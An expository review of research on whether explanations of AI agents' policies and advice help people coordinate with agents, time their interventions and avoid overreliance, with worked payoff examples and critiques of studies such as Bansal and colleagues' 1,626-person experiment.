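# Do Explanations of an AI Agent's Policy Help People Work With It and Know When to Intervene?

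## How an explanation could make a human and an agent perform better together

An explanation of an AI agent's policy describes, in words, pictures or examples, how the agent chooses what to do. An agent is a program or robot that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as an automated car on a motorway, a character in a game, or a language model that edits code and runs commands. People who work with and supervise such agents should work with them more smoothly and step in at better moments if they know how the agents behave. Researchers in explainable AI have run many experiments to test this.

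Explainable AI is older than the systems it is now applied to. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, reasoned from written rules, and a doctor who wondered about a diagnosis could read the rules behind it. An agent that learned its behaviour by trial and error has no such rules to read, and it may take thousands of actions to finish a task. Researchers have therefore tried other kinds of explanation, such as short videos of the agent at work, decision trees that show its choices, or a line of on-screen text stating its current aim. People often like these explanations and feel better informed, but that doesn't necessarily mean that the human and the agent perform better together.

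### States, rewards and policies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which an agent tries actions and receives scores. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) gives the usual definitions. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of every car on a stretch of road. The agent takes an *action* (such as braking or changing lanes), the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that rates that step. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

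The *action-value*, written Q(s, a), is the average total reward the agent receives if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, with later rewards usually counting for less than earlier ones. Accelerating towards a stopped lorry might earn a little extra reward for speed in the next second, but its Q is very low because Q also includes the effect of the crash.

A person watching the agent seldom knows any of these numbers. She has a *mental model* instead, meaning her beliefs about how the agent behaves and where it fails. An explanation is meant to improve those beliefs. A *local explanation* accounts for a single decision, for instance by colouring the parts of the camera image that influenced it most. A *global explanation* accounts for the agent's behaviour across situations. Since nobody can look at every situation, a global explanation is often a *policy summary*, which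 is meant to convey the whole policy through a small selection of the agent's behaviour or a text describing it. Menkes and colleagues favour global explanations for supervisors, because a driver can hardly study a new explanation at every moment and decide immediately whether to take the wheel.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people operate machines, have a separate term for a person's grasp of the present moment: *situation awareness*. The definition goes back to Endsley in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military teams of people and AI systems, adopts it. It has three levels:

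1. Perception: noticing what is happening. The driver sees a lorry ahead and sees that the car has not slowed.
2. Comprehension: understanding what it means. She realises that the car has not recognised the lorry as an obstacle.
3. Projection: foreseeing what comes next. She expects the car to keep its speed and hit the lorry.

The report cites a meta-analysis that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. That is encouraging, though a skilled operator would probably score well on both even if awareness didn't improve performance. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) matches a kind of explanation to each level of situation awareness. The first explains the current state of the world, the second explains the agent's current decision, and the third explains enough of the agent's policy for a person to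 predict its next decision.

### From the explanation to the team's result

The *expected utility of the team* is the average result of human and agent together, after subtracting penalties such as those for intervening. If the agent's policy stays the same, an explanation can raise this figure only by changing what the person does. It has to improve her mental model of the agent, the improved model has to help her anticipate the agent or time her interventions better, and that has to improve the team's result. Menkes and colleagues reason this way about takeovers. A human who predicts the agent badly will either intervene too little, which worsens the team's result, or intervene needlessly and incur the penalty.

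Anticipating what an agent will do can help a person even when the agent does everything right. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) illustrates this with a small game in which the agent plays a soldier and a person plays a villager. If the villager knows that the soldier is about to cross a bridge to meet a skeleton coming from the south, he can move closer to the soldier for protection and carry on farming. The person fits his own work around the agent's without having to correct the agent.

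Interventions are meant for when the agent acts badly. An *intervention* is a human act that stops, overrides, corrects or temporarily replaces the agent. It can be small. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes interventions that neither shut the system down nor discard all its results. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), which studies agents that carry out tasks on websites with a person, counts each unbroken series of human steps as one intervention and records whether the agent gets control back afterwards.

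Coordinating with an agent requires knowing what it ordinarily does, but deciding when to intervene requires knowing where it fails, and those failures may occur in rare situations. A summary of typical moments could therefore help someone work with the agent but leave them poorly prepared to supervise it. A supervisor needs *appropriate reliance*, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

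An explanation may fail to help because the person never absorbs it. The National Academies committee points out that people generally cannot take in a long explanation when their workload is high. In fast-moving work, it expects explanations to build mental models for later, while a live display of what the system is doing supports the immediate decision. The mental model also goes out of date if the agent keeps learning. An explanation may also change the person's trust without changing her understanding. The committee cites studies in which explanations increased trust, with a risk of over-reliance, even when they contained no meaningful new information.

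A better mental model of the agent can also fail to improve performance. Someone may learn to predict what the agent does in situations it handles well, but not when it will fail. They may foresee a failure but react too slowly, or take over and do no better than the agent would have. The task may also be so easy that there is little room for improvement.

Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues found in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* that explanations helped people feel they understood what a software agent was doing but did not make the pairs finish faster. Sixteen people each played two sessions of a game with the agent. Each pair had to find coloured blocks hidden in rooms and deliver six of them in a set order, without seeing each other. In both sessions the agent sent messages about what it saw and where it was going. In one session it also gave its goal, for example that it was going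 to Room B3 to search for an orange block. Players rated how well they knew what the agent was doing at 6.1 on a seven-point scale with explanations and 5.1 without. The average time to finish was 596 seconds with explanations and 593 without.

Harbers and colleagues suggest five possible reasons for the lack of a measurable gain. Reading the messages may have taken as much time as the better coordination saved. Several players correctly assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate, so they had little to learn. In most situations, players could also guess the agent's goal from its action. The messages contained goals but no strategy, which may have been too little information to help. Finally, luck in finding blocks and players mistaking yellow for light green may have hidden any effect. This last reason is worth taking seriously because finishing times varied by roughly a hundred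 seconds between players, so a gain of ten or twenty seconds would have gone unnoticed, though the averages show no sign of one.

### When to intervene

For a single decision the rule is short: intervene when the expected gain from human action exceeds the cost of intervening. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, a method for training robots from people's corrections, build their model of human supervisors on a version of it that uses action-values:

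Q(s, the human's action) − average Q(s, the action she expects from the robot) > c

Here c is the effort of taking over. The person has to decide before the robot moves, so the average covers everything she thinks it might do, weighted by how likely she thinks each action is. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a household robot heading quickly for a jar at the edge of a countertop. A person will probably step in if the jar is glass, but is less likely to if it is plastic, because a fall would do little harm, even though her forecast of the robot's movement is the same. Their model allows for people calculating inexactly, so the chance of an intervention rises smoothly with the margin by which the gain exceeds the effort, and it is one half when the two are equal.

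An explanation mostly affects the forecast in the middle of that formula. It doesn't change the person's own skill or the effort of taking over. The formula treats a takeover as one action, whereas the formal model of Menkes and colleagues lets it last for a set number of steps. A person who receives advice instead of watching a running agent makes a similar comparison between accepting the answer and solving the problem herself.

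Real supervisors, however, seem to take over when progress stalls rather than when the robot chooses a single bad action. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people watched a simulated robot learn three manipulation tasks and took over whenever they wished. *Q-OIL* then scored the robot's actions using the action-values of a separately trained reference policy. By that measure, the robot's chosen action was about as good, relative to the best one available, when people intervened as when they did not. People took over when the total reward still obtainable from the robot's position had stopped rising over the last stretch of steps, or had dropped.

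Their corrections were also worse than the reference policy's actions. The researchers think this was partly because a task often has several good solutions. The robot might be learning to grasp an object from the right while the supervisor, who could not see the whole policy, steered it to the left. The evidence is limited because only eight people took part and the reference policy was itself trained. Still, waiting for a stall makes sense when a supervisor cannot predict the robot. An explanation that let her act before the stall would be useful even if her corrections did not improve.

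The value of an explanation that helps a supervisor intervene sooner depends on what the agent would otherwise do in the meantime. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that misreads a failing test, edits the wrong file, and then makes a worse diagnosis from the misleading output of its own edit. In an exploratory analysis of coding-agent logs, a statistical model that included earlier incidents predicted later ones better than a model that ignored them, though the sessions held back for testing contained only 52 incidents. If errors do make further errors more likely, a supervisor who notices late has to repair the damage as well as take over the task. Yan and colleagues also count penalties for checking the agent's work and for each handover, in both directions, so frequent switching carries a large total penalty even when every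 switch looks reasonable by itself.

For software agents, researchers can directly estimate the gain from intervening. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) randomises interventions during agents' runs on three benchmarks, including one of retail customer-service tasks, and estimates how the effect varies by type of action or state. Such estimates could show where human attention helps most, which a supervisor's mental model would ideally include.

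### What better timing is worth

The value of an explanation is the utility it adds for the team, minus the utility lost by attending to it. For example, suppose a human supervises an agent through 100 situations. In 80 of them, the agent earns 10 points and the human would earn 8. In the other 20, the agent earns 0 and the human would earn 10. Each takeover subtracts 2 points.

| Who takes over, and when | Share of the 20 bad situations | Share of the 80 good situations | Team total |
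|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever intervenes | 0% | 0% | 800 |
| The human always intervenes | 100% | 100% | 640 |
| Perfect timing | 100% | 0% | 960 |
| A person without an explanation | 50% | 20% | 816 |
| After an explanation that improves her timing | 80% | 10% | 896 |
| After an explanation that only raises trust | 20% | 5% | 816 |
| After an explanation that only raises suspicion | 80% | 50% | 768 |

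Taking over in a bad situation raises the score from 0 points to 8, after the deduction for taking over, so she can gain up to 160 points across the 20 bad situations. Taking over in a good situation lowers the score from 10 points to 6, so she can lose up to 320 points across the 80 good ones. The total is therefore 800, plus 160 times the share of bad situations in which she takes over, minus 320 times the share of good ones. Because good situations are so common, raising the rate of needless takeovers by 10 percentage points cancels the gain from raising the rate of well-placed ones by 20.

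The suspicious person and the well-informed one both catch 80% of the agent's failures. If a study measured only how often people caught failures, the two explanations would look equally good, even though the one that informs people adds 80 points and the one that makes them suspicious loses 48. If a study measured only how often people left a competent agent alone, the explanation that raised trust would look best, even though it saves 48 points by preventing needless takeovers but loses 48 through missed failures.

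If the person thinks the situation is bad with probability p, taking over earns 6 + 2p on average and leaving the agent alone earns 10 − 10p. By the single-decision rule, taking over is better once p passes one third. Only one situation in five is bad, so a person who cannot tell bad situations from good ones should leave the agent alone. An explanation has to help her pick out a group of situations in which the agent fails more than a third of the time, which a general warning that the agent sometimes fails does not do.

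The example also shows how demanding *complementary performance* is, which means a team result better than either the human or the AI achieves alone. A human who did all the work from the beginning, with no agent to take over from, would earn 840. The team without an explanation scores 816, better than the agent and worse than the human. With the explanation that improves her timing, it beats both. (The example puts no price on the human's time, and it leaves out whatever she might gain by fitting her own work around the agent's.)

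Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the behavioural value of an explanation as the same difference between expected utility with it and without it, which can be negative. They also recommend calculating the greatest possible gain before running any experiment. In the invented example, a decision-maker who knows only the overall odds earns 800 points and one with perfect information earns 960, so the greatest possible gain is 160 points. The person without an explanation already gets 16 of those. If the agent failed in 2 situations out of 100, the two scores would be 980 and 996. An explanation could then add at most 16 points over leaving the agent alone, and a study that found no benefit would provide little evidence about the explanation's quality.

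The attention an explanation takes reduces the gain it brings. If reading the explanation lowers the person's score by 0.8 points per situation, the 80-point gain is gone. Paleja and colleagues concluded that for expert players, the effect of having to attend to explanations outweighed the benefit, while novices gained. Some scores already include this effect. In the block game of Harbers and colleagues, the finishing time included the time spent reading, so subtracting reading time again would count it twice.

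### Testing understanding and testing results

Team results are slow and noisy to measure, so many researchers use a *proxy task*, a test of understanding such as predicting the agent's next action. Gyevnar and Towers note that the answers are easy to check. But they also point out that next actions can be easy to guess, and that a person who predicts single steps well may still not understand what the agent is doing over the hundreds of steps that follow. For teams, they propose measuring the score, the time taken and how often the human and agent get in each other's way. They distinguish oversight, where the human watches or instructs the agent, from support, where the agent helps with the human's task, and from cooperation, where both act in the same environment. A good result in one of these settings is weak evidence about the others.

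A team score needs a comparison, because people can do well with no explanation. Gyevnar and Towers therefore want every study to include a group that gets none, or perhaps only a plain description of the agent's next action. A result that Guo and colleagues reanalysed suggests also including a group that gets random explanations. People had to judge whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that had most influenced an AI model's prediction raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points over having no explanation. Highlighting words at random raised it by about 7, and the margins of error overlap. Much of the improvement may therefore have had nothing to do with understanding the model.

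Guo and colleagues also prove that a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from explanations of this kind. A program computes the explanation from the input and the model's output, so it adds nothing for someone who has both and knows how they relate to the truth. People reason imperfectly, and an explanation may help them use the information they already have. A newcomer to an agent also doesn't yet know how its behaviour relates to success and failure. She can learn about this from a policy summary, provided it covers the situations in which the agent fails.

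## Learning where an AI makes mistakes

Researchers have often studied advice to find out whether people make better decisions once they know where an AI fails. The AI recommends an answer, and the person either accepts it or works out her own, which is simpler than supervising an agent that acts for itself. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong the *error boundary*. For example, an AI that predicts which patients will return to hospital might be reliable except for older patients with high blood pressure. A doctor who knows this can use her own judgement for those patients and follow the AI's advice for everyone else.

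### An assembly line with an unreliable adviser

Bansal and colleagues tested how well people learn an error boundary from experience. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to inspect objects on a simulated assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective. Workers could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button that supplied the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for computing. They saw the result after every choice. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could not use their own expertise. They could earn a high score only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

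These payoffs make it very valuable to know the error boundary. Suppose Marvin is right about 80 objects out of 100. A worker who accepts every recommendation gains 320 cents and loses 320 cents, so she ends with nothing. A worker who always computes the answer herself also ends with nothing. A worker who knows the boundary accepts the 80 correct recommendations, computes the other 20 answers and earns 320 cents.

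The researchers varied how simple Marvin's errors were, with 25 workers in each condition. Marvin might fail only on red squares in a simple condition, and on both red squares and small circles in a more complicated one. Teams scored higher when a single combination of features described the errors. They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible patterns to consider. Scores rose when the single combination included more features, which the researchers attributed to the errors being more specific. Marvin may also have made fewer errors when the combination was narrower.

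They also varied how consistent the errors were. In the most consistent version, Marvin failed on every object that fitted the pattern and on no others. In two other versions, it failed on only some of the objects that fitted, 85% in one and 70% in the other, and never on the rest. In all three, the share of workers who chose correctly rose towards 100% with practice. In a fourth version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and on 15% of those that didn't, and the share stayed close to 50%.

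The fourth version was harder to learn, and it also gave workers less reason to learn. Accepting Marvin's advice on an object outside the pattern earns 4 cents when Marvin is always correct on those objects, but an average of 1 cent when it is correct on 85% of them. Even a worker who knew the pattern perfectly would therefore have earned little from it.

One worker's choices show how costly it can be to learn from experience. Marvin failed on small circles. After a loss, she began to overrule it on small red circles, but she then lost several times by not overruling it on small blue ones. She learned to overrule Marvin on those too, and then made another mistake on a small red circle. She made most of her mistakes before about the 45th round. One sentence telling her that Marvin fails on small circles could have spared her most of those losses, which were 16 cents each.

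The experiment probably makes people look like better learners than they are. The researchers discarded the lowest-performing quarter of workers to remove spam, which would also have removed people who tried honestly and never found the pattern. The setting was also unusually easy to learn from, because workers got immediate feedback and most versions had a tidy pattern to find.

People appear to learn slowly in more ordinary tasks. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants found out whether the AI had been right and then stated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of the trials, the stated belief did not change. On average, beliefs moved about half as far as a standard statistical rule for learning from evidence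 would imply. The paper cautions that people may have rounded their answers or left small changes unreported. Still, participants only had to track one figure, the AI's accuracy in a task, which is much less detailed than an error boundary.

### When an update moves the errors

A person who has learned an error boundary can lose the benefit when developers update the AI. Bansal and colleagues describe their earlier experiment, from *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), in which a more accurate AI could make the team perform worse because the update had introduced errors in cases where people had learned to trust the AI. They measure an update's *compatibility* as the percentage of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

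The assembly-line payoffs show how this can happen. In the invented example below, the old version is right on 80 of 100 objects, and the worker knows which ones. Both updates raise this to 85. One corrects 5 errors, while the other corrects 15 and introduces 10 new ones.

| | Old version | Update that only corrects errors | Update that also adds errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations out of 100 | 80 | 85 | 85 |
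| Compatibility with the old version | n/a | 100% | 87.5% |
| Earnings if the worker keeps her old habits | 320 cents | 320 cents | 120 cents |
| Earnings once she knows the new boundary | 320 cents | 340 cents | 340 cents |

Neither update helps the worker much, because she was already computing the answers Marvin got wrong. The new errors can hurt her much more, since they appear in cases she no longer checks. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore recommends training updated models with a penalty for new errors in cases where users have learned to trust the model.

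Team performance eventually recovers as users revise their mental models, according to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025). The paper argues that recovery may take longer if users cannot tell how the AI's reasoning has changed. Explaining an update might speed recovery, particularly if the explanation listed the cases where the AI had become less reliable.

### When to accept advice

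Even someone who knows exactly how often an AI errs must decide how often is too often. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive a rule for this. A correct decision earns 1 and an error costs β. Solving the problem oneself costs λ in time and effort, whether or not the answer is right. The person's own accuracy is a, and p is the chance that the AI's recommendation is correct. The two choices then earn, on average:

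Accepting: p − β(1 − p) = (1 + β)p − β

Solving: a − β(1 − a) − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ

Accepting is at least as good as solving when

p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

For a person who is right 90% of the time, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. If the AI is right 65% of the time, accepting its advice and solving the problem herself both have an expected value of 0.3. She should accept advice from an AI that is right 70% of the time, even though she is more accurate, because solving the problem uses up half the value of a correct answer. If the penalty for an error were 5 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to about 0.82 and she should solve the problem herself. The assembly line fits the same formula with a = 1, β = 4 and λ = 1, which gives a threshold of 0.8.

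The accuracy threshold for accepting an AI's advice determines which facts about the AI are worth teaching. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time on one kind of case and 70% on another. If the threshold is 65%, a person who learns to tell the two apart should still accept the advice on both, so knowing the difference doesn't help her. If the threshold is 82%, she should accept the advice on the first kind and solve the second herself. An explanation could therefore describe the AI's weaknesses accurately without affecting the team's result.

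The derivation assumes that the person is equally accurate on every case and always makes the better choice. It also assumes that she learns p from an accurate confidence figure shown with the recommendation. If the figure is inaccurate, she needs other signs that the AI may be wrong. Bansal and colleagues give the example of Tesla drivers, who may learn to override Autopilot based on the road, the weather and sun glare.

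Developers could also use the formula to change the AI instead of teaching the person. If she solves every case in which the AI's confidence is below the threshold, the AI's accuracy on those cases doesn't matter to the team. Developers could accept lower accuracy there to make the AI more reliable when she accepts its advice, or confident enough for her to accept it more often. The researchers tried this by training classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, to maximise the team's expected utility. They used four real datasets (two on different kinds of credit decision, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital) and two artificial ones. They trained two types of classifier on each, which gave 12 comparisons with ordinary training for accuracy. No people took part. The researchers assumed a perfectly accurate person who followed the rule, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5.

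Expected utility rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons, stayed level in one and fell in one. On the hospital data, it rose from 0.694 to 0.760 with the simpler classifier. But this measure depends on the classifier's own confidence. A correct recommendation made with 80% confidence counts as 0.6 if the person accepts it, although the team actually earns 1. A classifier can therefore improve its expected utility by becoming more confident in its correct answers, without getting more answers right.

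The researchers also calculated what the team would actually have earned from its right and wrong decisions. By that measure, the new training made the result worse in 9 of the 12 comparisons, including all eight on real data. On the hospital data, the actual average fell from 0.800 to 0.765 with the simpler classifier. In four comparisons, on the reoffending data and one of the credit datasets, both measures ended at 0.500. The person would earn the same by solving every case alone, so the retrained classifier added nothing. The ordinary classifiers had raised actual earnings in those comparisons to between 0.520 and 0.575.

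Bansal and colleagues suspected that their training procedure had got stuck, so they cut each dataset down to two features and searched exhaustively for the best simple classifier. The mismatch between the measures remained. Searching directly for the highest actual earnings worked a little better, but on new cases from the real datasets the best gain over ordinary training was only 0.007. Their theoretical point, that the most accurate AI need not be the best one for a team, still stands, but their method of training for team utility did not deliver the benefit on real data.

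### Telling people about the errors

Developers can tell users about an AI's weaknesses rather than leave users to discover them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users short descriptions of how well an AI performs on particular groups of cases. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2023 experiment in which Mozannar and colleagues taught people an AI's failure patterns. The lessons improved people's accuracy when an AI helped them classify images, but not when the language model GPT-3.5-turbo helped them answer multiple-choice exam questions.

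Stringham and colleagues repeated the language-model part with a different measure. Twenty people said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them got better at predicting where the model would fail, and the average improvement was large, at 0.88 standard deviations. The study had no untaught group for comparison, so people may have improved partly because they were seeing the questions a second time. The effect also varied greatly by subject, with accuracy at predicting failures rising from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but falling from 50% to 8% for machine learning, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit.

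The accept-or-solve rule helps explain why people could learn the failure patterns and still answer no more questions correctly. Someone who can only guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so she should accept the advice of an AI that is right a third of the time, even if she knows it will probably be wrong. The lessons may also cover questions on which people should still accept the AI's advice. Stringham and colleagues treat a group of questions as worth teaching about if the model gets at least one wrong for every two it gets right. A model that just meets this criterion is right 67% of the time, which is above the 65% threshold in the earlier example. The person in that example would do worse if she followed a guideline not to use the AI for such questions.

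A stronger model may also have fewer error patterns worth teaching. On a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers found five kinds of problem that met their standard for GPT-3.5-turbo, covering 37.6% of its errors. For the more capable GPT-4o, they found only one, covering 11.2%. They grouped the problems only by the skill required, so other patterns may exist. But if a better model's remaining errors are more scattered, a short lesson will prepare people for fewer of them.

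People can understand how an AI works without knowing where it fails. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and Liao, 2026), 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Some participants read a description of what the assistant did, and others read an explanation of how it worked. The second group understood the system better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The explanation may have made the assistant seem more trustworthy without helping people notice its bad suggestions.

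### Operators who received a mental model

In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) used written instructions to give people a mental model of two AI agents and measured the team's results. Eighty people recruited online managed disaster relief in a storm-struck city. In each of 12 tasks, they placed a food supply and a generator on a map, and they scored more for locations that better suited the population, power cuts, flooding and no-go areas. One agent suggested where to put the food and the other where to put the generator, and each was right half the time. Both agents also gave participants a map that combined the flooding and no-go data.

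There were four groups of 20 participants. For two groups, the agents' maps always agreed but were wrong in 6 of the 12 tasks. For the other two, the maps could conflict because one agent or the other supplied a wrong map in 6 tasks. After five practice tasks, only one group in each pair read instructions about the agents' mental models of each other and how these affected the maps.

The instructions made no detectable difference to scores when the maps agreed. When the maps conflicted, people without the instructions scored higher on average. Narayanan and Feigh emphasise that people with the instructions improved by about 1.03 points per task, compared with 0.57 for those without. Only the larger rate was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the two rates differ by 0.46 points and each has an uncertainty of about 0.4, so the experiment doesn't establish that the instructions helped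 people improve faster.

Narayanan and Feigh report test statistics but no standard effect sizes. Their statistic for decision time is 50.25, but the test cannot exceed 39 when it compares 40 people, so they probably counted each person's 12 decisions as separate observations. That would make the findings look more certain than they are. If so, the instructions accounted for about 2% of the variation in ranked scores when the maps conflicted (an unfavourable effect) and roughly 7% to 10% of the variation in ranked decision times.

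People who read the instructions decided faster and consulted the data less often, and they reported less effort and mental demand when the maps conflicted. They also accepted more of the agents' suggestions, but were no better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Narayanan and Feigh suspect that the instructions gave people an "illusion of understanding" at first, while those without them noticed the conflicting maps and checked more carefully. Everyone could see the conflict, which was itself a warning that something was wrong. The instructions explained why the maps might differ, but knowing which map to believe would have been more useful.

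The scores in this experiment don't account for the manager's time. In a real emergency, a manager with many decisions to make might reasonably accept slightly worse placements in order to decide faster.

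## Explaining an AI's advice: a study with 1,626 people

Explaining each recommendation might help people catch an AI's mistakes even if they haven't learned where it fails. For instance, a doctor could reject a diagnosis after noticing that it rested on an irrelevant detail. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on three tasks with 1,626 people recruited online. People who saw the AI's recommendations did better than people working alone or the AI alone. But adding explanations produced no measurable improvement over showing the recommendations with only a figure for the AI's confidence.

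### Why the AI had to be about as accurate as the people

Earlier studies had found that people made more accurate decisions with an AI's help when it explained its recommendations. Bansal and colleagues compiled eight of these studies and noticed that in each case the AI would have done better with no person involved. Four of the results were:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person and AI together |
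|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting someone's income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In the first row, people working alone did barely better than chance. If one of them copied the AI's answer on a random 65% of the reviews and used her own judgement on the rest, she would average about 74%, almost exactly what the team scored. When the AI is this much better than the person, an explanation can raise the team's accuracy just by leading the person to agree with the AI more often, even if she understands nothing about the AI's mistakes.

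Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. If a person is right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, copying the AI's answers at random cannot raise her accuracy above 84%. She can exceed that only by accepting the AI's right answers more often than its wrong ones. Similar accuracy also makes her more likely to know some of the answers the AI gets wrong. A much less accurate person might fail on every item the AI fails on and so be unable to correct any of its mistakes.

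### The tasks and the explanations

In two of the tasks, participants read 50 beer reviews or 50 Amazon book reviews and judged whether each was mostly positive or mostly negative. In the third, they answered 20 multiple-choice questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Participants took about 17 seconds per review and about a minute per LSAT question. They learned after each answer whether it was correct.

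The pay scheme discouraged people from blindly copying the AI. They earned 5 cents for each review they judged correctly, plus a bonus of 50 cents if they got more than 90% right or a dollar if they got more than 95%. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews, so nobody could earn a bonus just by following it.

One group in each task worked without the AI. A second group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, shown as a percentage. The remaining groups saw both of these and an explanation, which took one of several forms:

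- A top-one explanation supported only the answer the AI recommended. For reviews, a program called LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.
- A top-two explanation also showed the evidence for the AI's second choice, in a different colour.
- An adaptive explanation showed the evidence for one answer when the AI was confident and for two when it was less sure. For reviews, the dividing line was the AI's median confidence, about 89%.
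- An expert explanation came from a person instead of a program. One of the researchers picked out a convincing phrase for each side of every review. For the law-school questions, a researcher shortened the preparation book's explanations of the right answers and wrote arguments in the same style for the wrong ones.

The researchers included expert explanations to find out whether better explanations would help more. For reviews, they tested expert explanations only in the adaptive form. For the law-school questions, they used only expert explanations because they found no program that could write reasonable ones.

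The figure of 1,626 includes everyone recruited, even those who failed the screening questions. The paper reports about 100 people in each condition after screening. (Its numbers for the law-school task don't fit together, since 35% of the 508 recruits passed, which is about 178 people and too few for several groups of 100.)

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw top-one explanations reached 88%. With groups of about 100 and the spread of scores that Bansal and colleagues report, the margin of error on that one-point difference is roughly 1.5 points. The explanations may have lowered accuracy slightly, but they are unlikely to have raised it by as much as one point.

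| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law-school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People alone, in pilot tests | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Relative gain over people alone from seeing the recommendation and confidence | about 9% | 2.2% | 20.1% |
| Further gain from top-one explanations | none detected | none detected | none detected |
| Effect of top-one explanations when the AI was wrong, compared with confidence only | less accurate | 5% more accurate | less accurate |

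In all three tasks, every group with the AI's help achieved complementary performance, but no kind of explanation did significantly better than showing only the AI's confidence. Adaptive explanations did not help significantly, and neither did replacing the program's highlights with an expert's.

The averages combine two opposite effects. Top-one explanations generally made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and law-school questions when it was wrong. Both effects occurred because people agreed with the AI more often. The explanations here increased *overreliance*, which means accepting wrong advice. The trust-only explanation in the worked example of supervision similarly led to fewer needless takeovers but more missed failures.

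The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong about 8. If people's accuracy rises by one percentage point on the 42, it can therefore fall by five points on the 8 without lowering their overall score. The same explanations would make the team's result worse in work where accepting a bad recommendation does more harm than rejecting a good one.

The paper reports no significance tests for this split between right and wrong advice, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that explanations did not raise overall accuracy. But an earlier pilot study of beer reviews, with 50 people in each group, showed the same pattern.

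Book reviews were the exception. When the AI was wrong on this task, people who saw top-one explanations were more accurate. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes themselves and learned to rely on it less. But they also say that the AI's and people's errors overlapped more on book reviews than on the other tasks, which is hard to reconcile with that suggestion.

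As intended, adaptive explanations led people to agree with the AI less often when it was unsure and they could see the case for another answer. But doubting the AI is useful only if the person then finds the right answer, and the explanations may not have helped with that.

People still liked the expert adaptive explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw them called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The gap was at least as large on the other two tasks.

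### Why the confidence figure was hard to beat

People could already tell from the AI's confidence where most of its mistakes were. It got 24 of the 25 beer reviews it was most confident about right, and 18 of the other 25. A person who accepted every recommendation in the confident half and judged the rest herself, with her usual accuracy of 82%, could expect to get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 of the 50 reviews right. That is 89%, the same as the group that saw only the AI's confidence.

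This calculation assumes that people are as accurate on reviews that are hard for the AI as on the others. Most participants also probably did not follow such a strict rule, though some came close. Bansal and colleagues read a sample of participants' comments on how they had used the AI. Of the 90 people who mentioned its confidence, about a quarter described a threshold below which they distrusted the AI, usually between 80% and 100%.

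A confidence figure also gives the chance that the recommendation is right, which the person needs to apply the accept-or-solve rule. An explanation has to add something beyond that. It could expose the rare confident mistake or help the person solve the cases where the AI is unsure. Highlighted words are not obviously suited to either task.

Explanations might have helped more if people had not had a reliable confidence figure. The raw figures for the reviews matched the AI's real accuracy poorly, so the researchers corrected them before the experiment. Explanations may also save time. The study did not test this, but 29 people commented that the highlights helped them skim the text.

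### When checking is cheap

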